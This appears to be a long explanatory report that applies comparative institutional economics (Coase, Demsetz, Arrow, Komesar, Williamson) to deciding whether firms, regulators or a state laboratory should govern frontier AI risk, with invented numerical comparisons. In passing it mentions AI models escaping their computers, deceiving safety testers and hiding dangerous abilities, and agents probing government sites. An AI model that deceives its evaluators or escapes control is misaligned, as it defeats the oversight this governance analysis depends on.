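# Comparing imperfect governments and imperfect firms as holders of frontier AI risk

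## Who could hold frontier AI risk, and what it means to compare them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time, which can now write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, act on computers with little supervision. Their risks extend beyond the people who build or buy them, and include cyberattacks on hospitals and banks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over the systems themselves. Somebody has to decide how much of that risk to run. Comparative institutional analysis is a method from economics and law for choosing that decision-maker by comparing real candidates, with their faults and costs, and picking the one that would do best in practice. For frontier AI, the candidates are firms, governments and combinations of the two.

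### What a custodian decides

The custodian of a frontier AI risk is whoever has the authority to take, reduce or end the risk and answers for the result. Most of the job involves decisions about training, release, security and shutdown. The custodian decides whether to start a training run, how large to make it and which test results would halt it. Release ranges from giving a few vetted customers access to publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Security means protecting the weights from theft and preventing the model from escaping the computers it is meant to run on. Shutdown means withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

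These decisions constrain one another. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model down, since anyone with a copy can keep running it. A company with poor security may lose that ability without choosing to.

Arguments about who should control AI often merge three separate things: owning the system, regulating it and paying for the harm it does. Each can fall to a different party. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) described the law on fires started by sparks from British steam engines. Private companies owned the engines, Parliament authorised their use, and a landowner whose woods burned usually bore the loss, provided that the company had built and run the engine with care. When Parliament later nationalised the railways, the rule about sparks stayed the same. A state takeover of an AI laboratory would likewise change who owns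 the models without deciding who compensates the victims of an accident.

### Five candidates

Five arrangements cover most of the range.

| Candidate custodian | Who owns the model | Who can stop a training run or a release | Who pays when outsiders suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The firm | The firm | Mostly the outsiders |
| Developer under liability law | The firm | The firm, with damages in mind | The firm, as far as its assets and insurance stretch |
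| Developer under a regulator | The firm | The firm or a public agency | Depends on the statute |
| Licensed private overseer | The firm | The firm or a private body that holds a public licence | Depends on the terms of the licence |
| State laboratory | The state | The state | Taxpayers or the outsiders, depending on when the state lets people sue it |

The private overseer is the least familiar of these. A government would license private companies to write safety rules and check that developers follow them, and each developer would have to accept oversight from one of these companies. In a state laboratory, a public body trains and keeps the models itself.

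Even a developer "alone", as in the first row, faces criminal law, contract law and the ordinary courts, and how well it would perform as custodian depends a good deal on them. Coase complained that economists who praised or condemned "laissez faire" never specified which legal and political system came with it. He also expected a government to look kindly on harmful activities it was itself promoting. That worry applies to the state laboratory in the last row, and to a regulator whose government wants a national AI champion.

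In October 2026, developers make most of the decisions about frontier AI risk. OpenAI itself chose to pause training of its latest models in September, and it made resumption depend on its own confidence in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). Governments influence these decisions from outside, through legislation in the European Union and some American states and through a White House accord that six technology companies signed voluntarily. The current arrangement therefore falls somewhere between the first three rows of the table.

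### How arrangements fail

An institution here is a real process for making decisions, such as a market, a firm, a regulator, a court or a public agency. *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, by the legal scholar Daniel Cole, collects several pages of rival definitions. The economic historian Douglass North defines institutions as the rules of the game in a society, while the legal scholar Neil Komesar defines them as large-scale decision processes such as markets, courts and politics. Komesar's definition suits this comparison better, but he often treats a corporation as an actor within the market and not as an institution. This report counts firms as institutions because a frontier developer's safety team, board and investors may disagree over whether to release a model, and the comparison has to judge how the firm settles that disagreement.

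An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. If a developer releases a model and criminals use it to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital's losses don't appear in the developer's accounts. A market failure occurs when private decisions leave avoidable losses, often because of externalities. For example, two rival developers may each cut safety testing short to avoid launching second, even if both would prefer that both test for longer. Government failure occurs when the decisions of public authorities leave avoidable losses. An agency might approve a dangerous model because all its information about the tests came from the company that ran them.

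Kenneth Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, argued that whether a market fails depends on how people have organised the activity. A single owner of both the model and the hospital would count the damage among its own costs, and the externality would disappear, though other problems would no doubt replace it. Arrow thought economists should look at the broader category of transaction costs, which hamper markets in general and sometimes prevent them from forming.

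A transaction cost is the cost of finding, negotiating, monitoring, enforcing and adapting an arrangement between parties. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, endorsed a shorter version by Carl Dahlman, who grouped the costs into search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement. Policing can be hard in frontier AI. Suppose an insurance policy pays out if a model deceives its safety testers. Arrow pointed out that parties cannot make a contract depend on an event if one of them cannot tell whether it has happened. As long as nobody can reliably detect the deception, the policy is close to worthless, even if both sides want it.

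### From Pigou to Coase

For much of the twentieth century, economists who found a market failure tended to go straight to a government remedy. The main text in this tradition was *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. Pigou looked for cases where a business imposed costs on people without compensating them, so that its private gain exceeded society's, and asked what the state could do about the difference. His successors settled on a few standard remedies: make a smoky factory liable for the damage it causes, tax it by the same amount, or move it out of residential districts.

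Pigou himself gave taxes only qualified support, as Coase noted. Coase thought economists had learned the more confident doctrine largely by word of mouth. Harold Demsetz was less forgiving of Pigou in *The Problem of Social Cost*, a 2011 essay that shares its main title with Coase's article. Demsetz had argued since 1969 against judging real institutions by an ideal, and he objected that Pigou's state somehow knows the facts and acts on them more cheaply than private parties could.

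Coase used a numerical example to criticise these remedies. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A filter would cost $90 a year, but the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A tax of $100 makes the factory install the filter, so society spends $90 to prevent a loss it could have avoided for $40. Coase concluded that harm is reciprocal, because stopping the factory from hurting its neighbours hurts the factory and its customers, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. The same question arises with an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. It may be cheaper for banks to repair their systems than for a developer to withhold the model from everyone, but nobody can tell without comparing the two costs. The point matters much less for a harm such as an engineered epidemic, where the people at risk can take few precautions.

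His railway example goes further, because no available rule produces the best result. One train a day provides services worth $150 a year, and two provide $250. Each train uses $50 of resources and burns $60 of crops. The best outcome is one train, which leaves a surplus of $40, because a second would add $100 of services and $110 of costs.

If the railway does not have to pay for the crops it burns, it runs both trains. Pigou's remedy would be to make it pay. But farmers who expect compensation have no reason to keep their crops away from the line, and Coase supposed that the burnt crops would double. Even the first train would then earn $150 against $170 in costs, and the railway would close. The choice is therefore between no railway and a railway that pays no compensation, which yields a surplus of $30 minus whatever the farmers lose by leaving land near the track idle. Someone who compared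 that railway only with the one-train ideal would have condemned it, and would have ended up with a worse outcome if the idle land cost less than $30.

The article's best-known idea is that without transaction costs, when bargaining is free and everyone knows who holds which right, the parties will agree on the most valuable use of their resources, whoever held the right at first. The law then affects who pays whom but not how the resources are used. Coase had already reached a version of this in a 1959 study of the American broadcasting regulator, and *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, by the historian of economics Steven Medema (2021), sets out the numbers in Coase's example. A confectioner's noisy machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Working elsewhere would cost the doctor $200, and doing without the machinery would cost the confectioner $100. If the doctor has the right to quiet,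 the confectioner will not pay the $200 it would take to buy it, and the machinery stops. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor pays the confectioner between $100 and $200 to stop the machinery.

Now suppose that reaching and enforcing the bargain costs $150. If the doctor holds the right, nothing changes. If the confectioner holds it, a deal would cost more than the $100 the two could gain from it, so the machinery keeps running even though it harms the doctor more than stopping it would harm the confectioner. The initial assignment of rights can therefore decide the outcome when transactions cost something.

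Coase was interested in this case. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, writes that Coase never meant to offer a theorem and used free bargaining as a convenient fiction, to show that Pigou's followers were also reasoning about a fictional world. The economist George Stigler gave the result its name, and the legal scholar Pierre Schlag (2013) argues that attention to it has almost completely obscured the article's wider criticism of economics. According to Medema's archival work, Coase at first only dimly saw how transaction costs affected his conclusion, until readers of his 1959 draft pointed it out. In the published version, he warned that with many people on each side "the market may become too costly to operate".

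Frontier AI is very different from the case of the doctor and the confectioner. The people a dangerous release might harm number in the billions, most of them cannot judge the odds, and no one could gather them to negotiate. So it matters a great deal whether the law lets a developer release a model until somebody stops it, or forbids the release until somebody permits it. The free-bargaining result does not support leaving frontier AI to the market.

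Demsetz doubted that Coase had found an inefficiency even when bargaining is costly. Nobody calls it waste when goods are not shipped because the freight would cost more than the value they would gain by moving, and Demsetz saw no reason to treat an abandoned bargain differently. His objection holds unless some other arrangement could have reached the same result for less, and Coase went on to look for such arrangements. A firm can buy up all the parties' rights and replace bargaining with orders. Coase described government as a kind of "super-firm" that can command without buying and use the police to enforce its orders, but that makes its rules under political pressure and without competitors. Doing nothing is also always an option.

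Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but he said this belief did not show where regulation should stop. He also said regulation was more likely to help where large numbers of people were involved, as with smoke. By that reasoning, public authority is a serious candidate for custody of frontier AI, though the comparison must include its costs and the cost of moving to it from the present arrangement.

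Coase made the point most bluntly in 1964, in remarks on the regulated industries that Cole quotes. He accepted that thinking about an optimal system might suggest improvements, but said its influence had generally been "pernicious" because it distracted economists from how the alternatives would work in practice. He wrote that the choice is between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures". Cole describes how people who forget this answer a market failure with a government programme, then call for the market again when the programme fails.

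In 1964, Coase had in mind small questions, such as whether to change the structure of an agency or amend one provision of a statute. Comparable questions for frontier AI would be whether a particular agency should be able to delay a release by ninety days, or whether a developer should have to carry insurance before starting a training run.

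## Demsetz's argument against judging real institutions by an ideal

Five years after Coase made that complaint, Demsetz turned it into a general argument in a critique of a 1962 paper by Arrow. Arrow had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention and that governments or other non-profit bodies should make up the difference. Demsetz objected mainly to moving from a flaw in the market to a public remedy.

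### Arrow's case for public funding

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how far perfect competition would direct the right amount of effort into invention, which he defined as the production of any new knowledge. His standard was Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Competition reaches it only under certain conditions, and Arrow argued that invention violates three of them because it is risky, the inventor can capture only part of the benefit, and knowledge brings increasing returns. The returns increase because a discovery costs the same to make whether one factory uses it or a thousand do.

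Arrow began with an imaginary economy that handles risk perfectly. A wheat farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain can sell, before the season starts, a promise to deliver 1,000 bushels if the rains are good and another to deliver 400 if they fail. Buyers pay in advance and receive wheat only if the weather named in the promise occurs. Arrow called these promises commodity-options. If there were a market for every one of them, the farmer would know his income before he knew the weather, and the people most willing to carry risk would carry it. Inventors could also choose projects on their merits, however uncertain the outcome.

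Real economies have insurance, company shares and cash, which partly protect people against risk. Arrow thought the protection could never be complete, because protection against a loss weakens the motive to prevent it. Insurers called this the moral factor, and economists now call it moral hazard. An owner with fire insurance, for example, takes less trouble to prevent fires. The problem would be worse with insurance against failed research, since an insurer could hardly tell bad luck from bad decisions. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered that an imperfect solution, and he still expected there to be too little investment in risky work.

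Knowledge is also hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. He can also copy it at little cost and compete with the seller. Patents only partly solve these problems. Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. A second inventor hears of this and tests chemically related metals. In principle the second owes something to the first, but a patent law that traced all such debts would be impossibly complicated. Where a patent does work, it puts a price on information that others could have used for nothing, so too few people use it.

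AI safety research has the same features. Suppose a developer finds a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding what it can do. Rivals can apply the method as soon as they read about it, and everyone is safer if they do, but the developer that paid for the research gets only a small part of the benefit.

Arrow also modeled part of the gap formally, leaving aside the difficulty of collecting payment. As a made-up example, suppose that people buy 100 − p units of a good at a price of p dollars. Competing firms make it for $60 a unit and sell it at that price, so they sell 40 units. An inventor then finds a way to make it for $50. She can charge the firms a royalty of $10 a unit, which earns her $400 and leaves the price and sales unchanged. If every firm could use the method for free, the price would fall to $50, sales would rise to 50 units, and consumers would gain $450. A monopolist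 protected from competition would gain less than the inventor. It would sell 20 units at $80 before the invention and 25 units at $75 afterwards, so its profit would rise by $225, from $400 to $625. An inventor facing a competitive industry would therefore spend up to $400 on developing the method, and a monopolist up to $225. If development cost $420, neither would pay for it, although the method would be worth $450 to consumers.

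Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy would underinvest in invention and research "(as compared with an ideal)", and that the underinvestment would be greatest in basic research. He thought an optimal allocation would require funding from the state or another body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria".

Arrow then spent nearly two pages on the difficulties of public funding. A funder has to decide how much to spend and how to keep the recipients efficient. To set the amount, Arrow suggested estimating the returns on past research and spending more when they exceeded the general rate of return, though he thought even past returns would be very hard to estimate. To examine efficiency, he looked at military research contracts, under which the government paid a firm's costs plus a fixed fee, whatever the firm produced. He did not doubt that this led to abuses, but a firm that did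 poor work risked losing the next contract, and payment by results would have exposed it to risks it could not insure. He worried more about how the government chose which contracts to sign. He cited Charles Hitch, a fellow economist at the RAND Corporation, who had argued that governments avoid risky research and centralise too much.

Hitch's comment follows Arrow's paper in the same volume. He recalled that before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps held competitions for new aircraft, and companies built prototypes with their own money and sent them to Dayton to be flown. The winner got a production contract, and the others lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force chose among drawings and usually reimbursed companies even for preparing them. Companies promised too much, officials favoured the most optimistic promises, and the winner then faced no further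 competition. The Air Force had changed its method because a new aircraft or missile now cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any company could risk. Hitch thought the waste was serious but saw no use in denouncing these contracts without proposing a practical alternative.

### The grass is always greener

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, described two ways of judging an institution. Someone who takes the "nirvana approach" compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and calls the arrangement inefficient if it falls short. The "comparative institution" approach, which Coase had urged, is to choose among the real alternatives. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach especially prone to three fallacies, and he found all of them in Arrow's paper. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic chapter from a Canadian think tank that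 favours free markets, reproduces many of Demsetz's main passages.

Arrow had concluded from the market's shortfall that public money was needed. Demsetz replied that nobody could find out whether public funding would do better "solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The Fraser Institute compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second. Demsetz knew that Arrow had discussed the problems of public funding at the end of his paper, but complained that this had not led Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market.

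Suppose investigators find that an AI developer cut short its safety tests to launch ahead of a rival, and that another month of testing would have revealed a serious flaw. A senator proposes that a federal agency approve every release. The developer's failure is a good reason to examine the agency as an alternative, but it isn't evidence of how often the agency would make mistakes. Given the same model, the agency's staff might not have thought to look for the flaw, or the White House might have pressed them to approve the model quickly to stay ahead of China.

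Economics teaching may encourage people to judge real institutions by an ideal. Farmer Hayek's blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reports a survey of 23 popular introductory textbooks, which on average mentioned market failure more than five times for every mention of government failure. A count of mentions is weak evidence that the textbooks reason badly, but students who read them get far more practice at finding fault with markets than with governments.

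### The free lunch

Arrow observed that real economies have no markets for commodity-options and concluded that they allocate risk badly. Demsetz replied that if running such markets would cost more than the better sharing of risk was worth, not creating them wastes nothing, and to call the result inefficient is "to deny that scarcity is relevant to optimality". In another 1969 paper, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), he wrote that eliminating every imperfection is efficient only if doing so costs nothing.

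Demsetz's objection applies to the method that costs $420 to develop and is worth $450. To gain the $30 difference, a government has to raise the $420 through taxes, which discourage some useful work, and pay officials to choose the right project. If the lost work and the officials' pay come to more than $30, people are better off without the method.

The equivalent mistake in AI would be to condemn a developer merely because its safety testing is incomplete. Suppose a developer checks a new model for 50 kinds of misuse and a critic names ten more. Each extra test takes up experts' time and delays a product that some people need, so the critic has to show that the ten tests would prevent enough harm to justify the time and delay.

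A developer's decision to skip tests is weak evidence that they weren't worth running. Demsetz's argument works best for someone like a farmer who goes without insurance. He bears any loss himself, so he has good reason to weigh the premium against the benefit. A developer that skips a test leaves most of the resulting risk with outsiders, who had no part in the decision.

### People could be different

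Arrow treated people's dislike of risk, and their carelessness once insured (moral hazard), as reasons why a market economy would invest too little in risky projects. Demsetz thought an efficient arrangement had to take both as given. If people dislike risk, avoiding it is one of the things they want, and any measure of efficiency should count it. He compared moral hazard to workers shirking when the employer isn't watching, which is one of the costs of employing people. Leaving some risks uninsured may be efficient, just as it is efficient to leave iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to extract.

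Demsetz added that public officials are subject to the same psychology. He believed that a better postal service was technically possible and looked economically promising, but that politicians, fearing they would lose office, avoided improvements that might put postal workers out of work.

In AI, a reformer might notice that a developer's safety staff own shares in the company and hesitate to block a launch. The reformer proposes giving the decision to a public safety institute, assuming its officials will care only about safety. Real officials also care about their careers. They will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice if they hold back a model that would have helped doctors, so they will probably be too cautious. For a harm as severe as an engineered epidemic, that bias may be a reason to prefer them to the company's staff, but the reformer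 can make that case only by comparing the two groups' actual motives.

Insuring developers against claims from people their models harm would create moral hazard, because an insured developer has less to lose from a careless release. An insurer or regulator trying to keep the developer careful needs information about its conduct. An article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that government regulators have, on average, no advantage in getting this information. An AI regulator, like an insurer, would probably know less than the developer, but a legislature could give the regulator the power to demand test results, which an insurer can get only by making them a condition of cover.

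### What Demsetz proved

Demsetz showed that a flaw in one arrangement is not evidence that another is better, but he did not show that the flawed arrangement is better. On insurance, he wrote that there "may well be" a superior alternative and that Arrow's charge of inefficiency was possibly wrong and "certainly is premature". Somebody who lists the ways a state laboratory might fail, and concludes that companies should keep control of frontier models, makes the same mistake of examining only one of the options. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives a similarly modest interpretation, in which the argument doesn't imply that all policies will work badly, only that a textbook market failure and its textbook solution are a starting point for looking at real institutions.

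Some of Demsetz's admirers claim more than he did. The Fraser Institute calls the absence of many commodity-options "a market success", arguing that markets weed out goods whose costs exceed their value. Demsetz only supposed that the costs were higher than the gains. A market may also be missing because whoever set it up would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone else. This is close to Arrow's point about inventors.

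Demsetz allowed an analyst to use an ideal as a benchmark, provided that the analyst compares every practical option with it and picks the one that falls least short. With the $420 method, an ideal arrangement would produce a net gain of $30. Under private development, nobody develops the method, so the net gain is zero and the shortfall is $30. A public programme with $12 in tax and administrative costs would produce $18 and fall short by $12. If those costs were $50, the programme would lose $20 and fall short by $50. An ideal custodian of frontier AI would release each model exactly when its benefits outweighed its expected harm. An analyst can ask how far a company and an agency would each depart from that, and in which direction.

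Arrow did something similar when he compared inventors' incentives under competition and under monopoly with each other and with the social benefit. Demsetz's closing passage is less even-handed. He accepted proposals to abolish legal monopolies because governments can abolish them and because market competition "operates in fairly predictable ways". He did not accept proposals to handle moral hazard outside the market, because nobody could yet predict how the government institutions would behave. Cole accuses him of breaking his own rule. For frontier AI, neither governments nor markets are very predictable, since companies have no long record of competing to build systems that could cause a catastrophe.

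### Did Arrow commit the fallacies?

Arrow's closing pages discuss the difficulties of public funding and the alternatives to it, contrary to the Fraser Institute's claim that he "just assumed" that the government would solve the problem. He named the two decisions that a public funder would find hardest, reported Hitch's view that officials avoid risky research, and considered other arrangements, such as contracts with individual researchers and institutes financed by industry or charities. He noted that universities, governments and private individuals already carried out most basic research, so public funding was a working institution in 1962. He also cited a study of the returns on hybrid corn research as encouraging evidence that the results of research could be measured.

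Demsetz was right that Arrow never weighed these difficulties against the market's shortfall. Arrow wanted public money partly because private investors avoid risky research, yet he cited a claim that governments avoid it as well. Without an estimate of which of them avoids it more, readers can't tell whether public funding would correct the problem or repeat it. Leaving out this comparison is a smaller fault than assuming that governments work well.

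The free-lunch charge applies particularly to Arrow's statement that it is "undoubtedly worthwhile" to create more ways of shifting risk, because he does not estimate what they would cost. His claim that invention receives too little investment is less open to the charge, because he says outright that the comparison is with an ideal.

Demsetz's charge that Arrow assumed people could be different is his weakest criticism. Arrow treated moral hazard as a permanent limit on insurance and wrote that the dilemma it creates "can never be completely resolved", which is hard to reconcile with that charge.

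### Whether free lunches exist

The adage that there is no such thing as a free lunch refers to saloons that gave away food and recovered the cost through drink prices. In *TISATAAFL* (John Q, 2015), the economist John Quiggin rejects it as a general truth. He defines a free lunch as a benefit with no opportunity cost, meaning that nobody has to give up anything of value to get it. He argues that without such benefits, humanity would never have risen above subsistence. A new technique that produces the same output from less of every input is a free lunch, and so is a reallocation of resources that leaves everyone better off. The adage holds only once people have exhausted technical progress and the economy works perfectly.

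Readers of the post looked for hidden drawbacks. One asked who pays to develop the better product. Another imagined a cook who chops one carrot a minute with a dull knife and could chop two a minute after spending five minutes sharpening it. Sharpening first is faster for more than ten carrots, but it leaves the cook with nothing to put in the pot for the first five minutes.

Quiggin's argument works against anyone who dismisses a reform merely by repeating the adage that there is no free lunch. It also undermines the Fraser Institute's inference that a missing market must be a success. It doesn't answer Demsetz, who never said that improvements were impossible. He objected that Arrow had called an arrangement inefficient without counting what it would cost to improve it. To answer him, a critic has to identify a particular waste and a workable way to end it. Suppose two AI developers each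 spend $5 million building nearly identical tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Sharing one test would save $5 million. They might need lawyers to check that sharing didn't break competition law, and a secure way to exchange material that could itself be dangerous. If that cost $1 million, they would still save $4 million between them.

A more serious reply to Demsetz concerns moral hazard. A government that knew no more than insurers might still improve on what they offer, for example by subsidising smoke alarms. How careful an insured person is depends partly on their other purchases and insurance policies, and so on prices that no single insurer controls. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) therefore reject as "simply wrong" the view that competing insurers already balance the benefits of cover against the carelessness it encourages, so that whatever they leave uninsured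 is better left that way. In a later article, Stiglitz states the general result that some government interventions can make people better off, even after counting the cost of gathering information and creating markets.

This is a better answer to the free-lunch charge than Quiggin's because it includes the costs that Demsetz accused Arrow of ignoring, but it leaves open whether real legislators would choose the right subsidy. Joseph Stiglitz himself wrote in a 1988 textbook, quoted by the Fraser Institute, that the political mechanism is "a far from perfect means for allocating resources".

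The legal scholars Kapczynski and Syed (2013) later made the comparison on Arrow's own subject and partly agreed with him. They argue that even perfect property rights would skew research, because it is easier to exclude people from some kinds of knowledge than from others. A drug company can charge for a patented pill but not for the discovery that exercise prevents the same disease. They call for a comparative approach to innovation policy and see their argument as a new justification for government funding. The same asymmetry is likely in AI, where a developer can charge for access to a more capable model but can hardly charge its rivals for the discovery that a particular way of training models is dangerous.

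## The steps of a comparison and the presumption for what already exists

Demsetz explained why economists should compare real institutions, but said less about how to do it. Other writers have filled in the method, and it comes down to five steps:

1. List the arrangements that could actually do the job.
2. Choose one yardstick and apply it to all of them.
3. Estimate how much each arrangement would lose, assuming the same kind of people in each.
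4. Add the cost of changing over from the present arrangement.
5. Rank the arrangements by total loss.

### Carrying out the steps

An arrangement belongs on the list only if it is compatible with whatever people refuse to give up. American public agencies work under heavy formal rules, partly because rival branches of government share power over them. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1999) objected to critics who condemn these rules but insist on keeping the division of powers. By the same reasoning, people who want developers to be able to appeal to the courts cannot list an AI agency that settles every case for good within a week.

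The arrangements being compared also have to be candidates for the same job. Douglass North judged political decision-making by how close it came to a world without transaction costs and concluded that it was far more prone to inefficiency than markets. Williamson objected that some of the hardest jobs end up with governments because no other arrangement handles them better. Suppose a state laboratory kept only the models that could help someone make a pathogen, and companies kept the rest. If the laboratory had more accidents per model, that wouldn't show that companies would handle the dangerous models better.

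Pareto optimality, Arrow's standard, is too strict a yardstick for most policy, because almost any reform harms somebody. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* gives the example of a rule that stops a factory owner from dumping toxic waste into a lake, which harms the owner. Most economists who compare institutions add up everyone's gains and losses, including transaction costs. Cole mentions other yardsticks, such as John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off and Amartya Sen's focus on what people are able to do with their lives. He doesn't mind scholars choosing different yardsticks if they say which one they are using, but he objects to people who judge by ideology, because they have settled the result before comparing anything.

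A fair estimate attributes the same weaknesses to officials and managers, as Demsetz insisted. Williamson assumes that people everywhere have limited foresight and that some will cheat when it benefits them. Barker (1996), in *A Comparative Institutional Approach to Law and Legal Institutions*, a guide to this kind of economics for New Zealand lawyers, argues that the same weaknesses may do more damage in government, because a central mistake affects everyone and leaves few alternatives. Barker warns of capture by lobby groups and by a government's own staff, who know more than ministers about how public services run. So an analyst who expects a developer's managers to hide bad test results from a regulator should also expect some officials to hide bad news from ministers.

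Barker, then chief analyst at the New Zealand Treasury, reduced the method to two steps: policymakers should first find out exactly what is wrong with a private arrangement and why, and then show that government could improve on it. That order puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a public solution, which is one source of the complaint that the method favours markets. But an analyst could just as well start with a public agency and ask whether a private arrangement would improve on it.

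People easily forget the cost of changing from one arrangement to another, or count it for only one side. Demsetz himself did this in a 1967 article on how private property arises. He described how hard it would be for hunters who share land to agree on limits when any member could hold out for a better deal, and concluded that private ownership was the better solution. But as Cole points out, he made no effort to estimate the cost of converting the shared land into private property.

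### Who takes part, and how much a process can handle

In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1996), Komesar added a test for the estimating step. He argued that agreeing on a social goal doesn't settle who should pursue it, because markets, politics and courts are all massive, complex and imperfect. To compare them, he looked at who takes part in each, how much money and effort they need to do so, and whether the process can handle the number of cases that would come to it.

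People tend to take part in politics when they have enough at stake to justify learning about an issue and organising. A few companies with billions at stake will therefore often influence a law more than millions of people who each stand to lose a little. Majorities can also use their votes to exploit a minority, so a political process can be biased towards either a minority or a majority.

When the test is applied to frontier AI, the participants differ by process. Managers, investors and paying customers all have some influence over a company's decision to release a model, but a person who might die in a resulting epidemic has none unless he is also a customer. He can vote for legislators, but developers can lobby them. He or his family can go to court only after the harm has happened, and only if they can show which model contributed to it.

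Komesar's best example of an overloaded process concerns American property law. The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. The legal scholar Richard Epstein wanted courts to award it much more often when a regulation merely reduces land's value, because he feared majorities would otherwise exploit landowners. Komesar replied that most such regulations come from small, well-organised groups. If the treasury compensates the landowner, taxpayers bear the cost and the group that wanted the regulation pays nothing extra, so it has an incentive to ask for more.

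His other objection was that the courts could hear only a small fraction of the claims that Epstein's rule would create. Hearing them all would take a judiciary so large that it would change character and might provoke a political backlash. Komesar concluded that society, including most property owners, might be better off putting up with the legislature's mistakes. To support this, he needed to show only that Epstein's alternative would probably do worse, without defending the legislature's record.

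An AI regulator could have the same trouble. Suppose an agency employs 20 expert evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year, and a proper review of a model takes one expert 24 weeks. The agency can complete about 38 reviews a year. If developers submit 100 models and major updates, the agency has to leave most of them waiting or cut the average review to about nine weeks of work. Estimating the benefit of licensing from the quality of a proper review would therefore overstate what the agency could achieve.

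Komesar also noticed that institutions tend to "fail together", often for the same reasons. If a developer can't tell whether its model is hiding a dangerous ability, a regulator or a judge will probably struggle as well. An analyst who counts this against the developer has to ask how much better the regulator or judge would do.

### A comparison with numbers

The figures in this example are invented and cover one generation of models. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm.

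| Custodian | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Other expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated firm | 3% | 30 | None | 30 |
| Licensed firm | 2% | 20 | 4 for compliance, 2 for capture | 26 |
| State laboratory | 1.5% | 15 | 8 for delay, 10 for abuse of power | 33 |
| Ideal custodian | | | | 5 |

The 10 units for abuse represent a 1% chance that the government uses its control of the models to do as much harm as the catastrophe would. The ideal custodian still loses 5 units, because a model with no risk would have few uses.

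The licensed firm ranks first, with a loss of 26. Someone who compares an arrangement only with the ideal can find real faults in it and still replace it with something worse. A critic who compares the unregulated firm this way will find an excess loss of 25 and may call for a state laboratory, which would raise the loss from 30 to 33. The same mistake can favour the unregulated firm. A critic who compares licensing only with the ideal will find an excess loss of 21, complain about paperwork and captured officials, and call for deregulation, which would raise the loss from 26 to 30.

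Measuring every option against the ideal, as Demsetz allowed, does not change the ranking. The losses of the three real arrangements exceed the ideal's by 25, 21 and 28.

Now suppose the unregulated firm is the present arrangement and switching to either of the others would add 5 to its total. The licensed firm's total rises to 31, the state laboratory's to 38, and the unregulated firm's stays at 30. On these figures it is better to keep the unregulated firm, although licensing would have been the better choice for a country with no existing arrangement.

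The state laboratory's rank depends heavily on the risk of abuse. If strong courts and an alert legislature could cut that risk from 1% to 0.2%, the expected loss from abuse would fall from 10 to 2 and the total to 25, which would put the laboratory first. It beats the licensed firm whenever the risk is below 0.3%. Analysts would struggle to estimate this risk to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so they shouldn't put much trust in a ranking that depends on it. With a changeover cost of 5, even the improved laboratory would only tie with the unregulated firm at 30.

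Changing the yardstick can also change the ranking. Suppose people care only about avoiding disaster, whether an accident or an abuse of power causes it. The chance of disaster is 3% with the unregulated firm, 2.5% with the original state laboratory and 2% with the licensed firm. The laboratory now ranks above the unregulated firm, because the 8 units it loses through delay no longer count.

The comparison also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 500, the expected losses would be 15 for the unregulated firm, 16 for the licensed firm and 20.5 for the state laboratory, so regulation wouldn't be worthwhile. If it caused a loss of 10,000, they would be 300, 206 and 258, and a changeover cost of 5 would hardly matter. These calculations weight every unit of loss equally, which is harder to defend when the loss is irreversible.

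The overloaded agency shows how Komesar's test affects the calculation. Licensing must bring the risk of catastrophe below 2.4% to justify the 6 units lost to compliance and capture. If rushed reviews reduce the risk only to 2.5%, the licensed firm loses 31 units, and the unregulated firm is better even without counting the changeover.

People who use figures like these have to state their assumptions, but they still need evidence for them. In *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, Gregory Shaffer (2017) calls comparative analysis "empty" without an assessment of how real institutions operate in particular contexts, including the effects of power and inequality. For frontier AI, that would require finding out how often developers have overruled their own safety staff and how often comparable regulators have caught what companies missed. Shaffer also argues that such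 findings are of no practical use without a framework to organise them.

### Williamson's presumption

Williamson turned the point about changing over into a general rule, the remediableness criterion. He presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient if nobody can describe a better feasible alternative and implement it "with expected net gains".

Under Williamson's criterion, the alternative must be feasible, which excludes the ideal custodian. Somebody must be able to describe it, so a feeling that there must be a better way isn't enough. Its gains must exceed the costs of implementing it, including the costs of getting it through the political process. These are expected gains, so Williamson judges people by what they could have known when they decided. In the invented example, licensing would save 4, so the unregulated firm meets the criterion if the change costs 5 and fails it if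 the change costs nothing.

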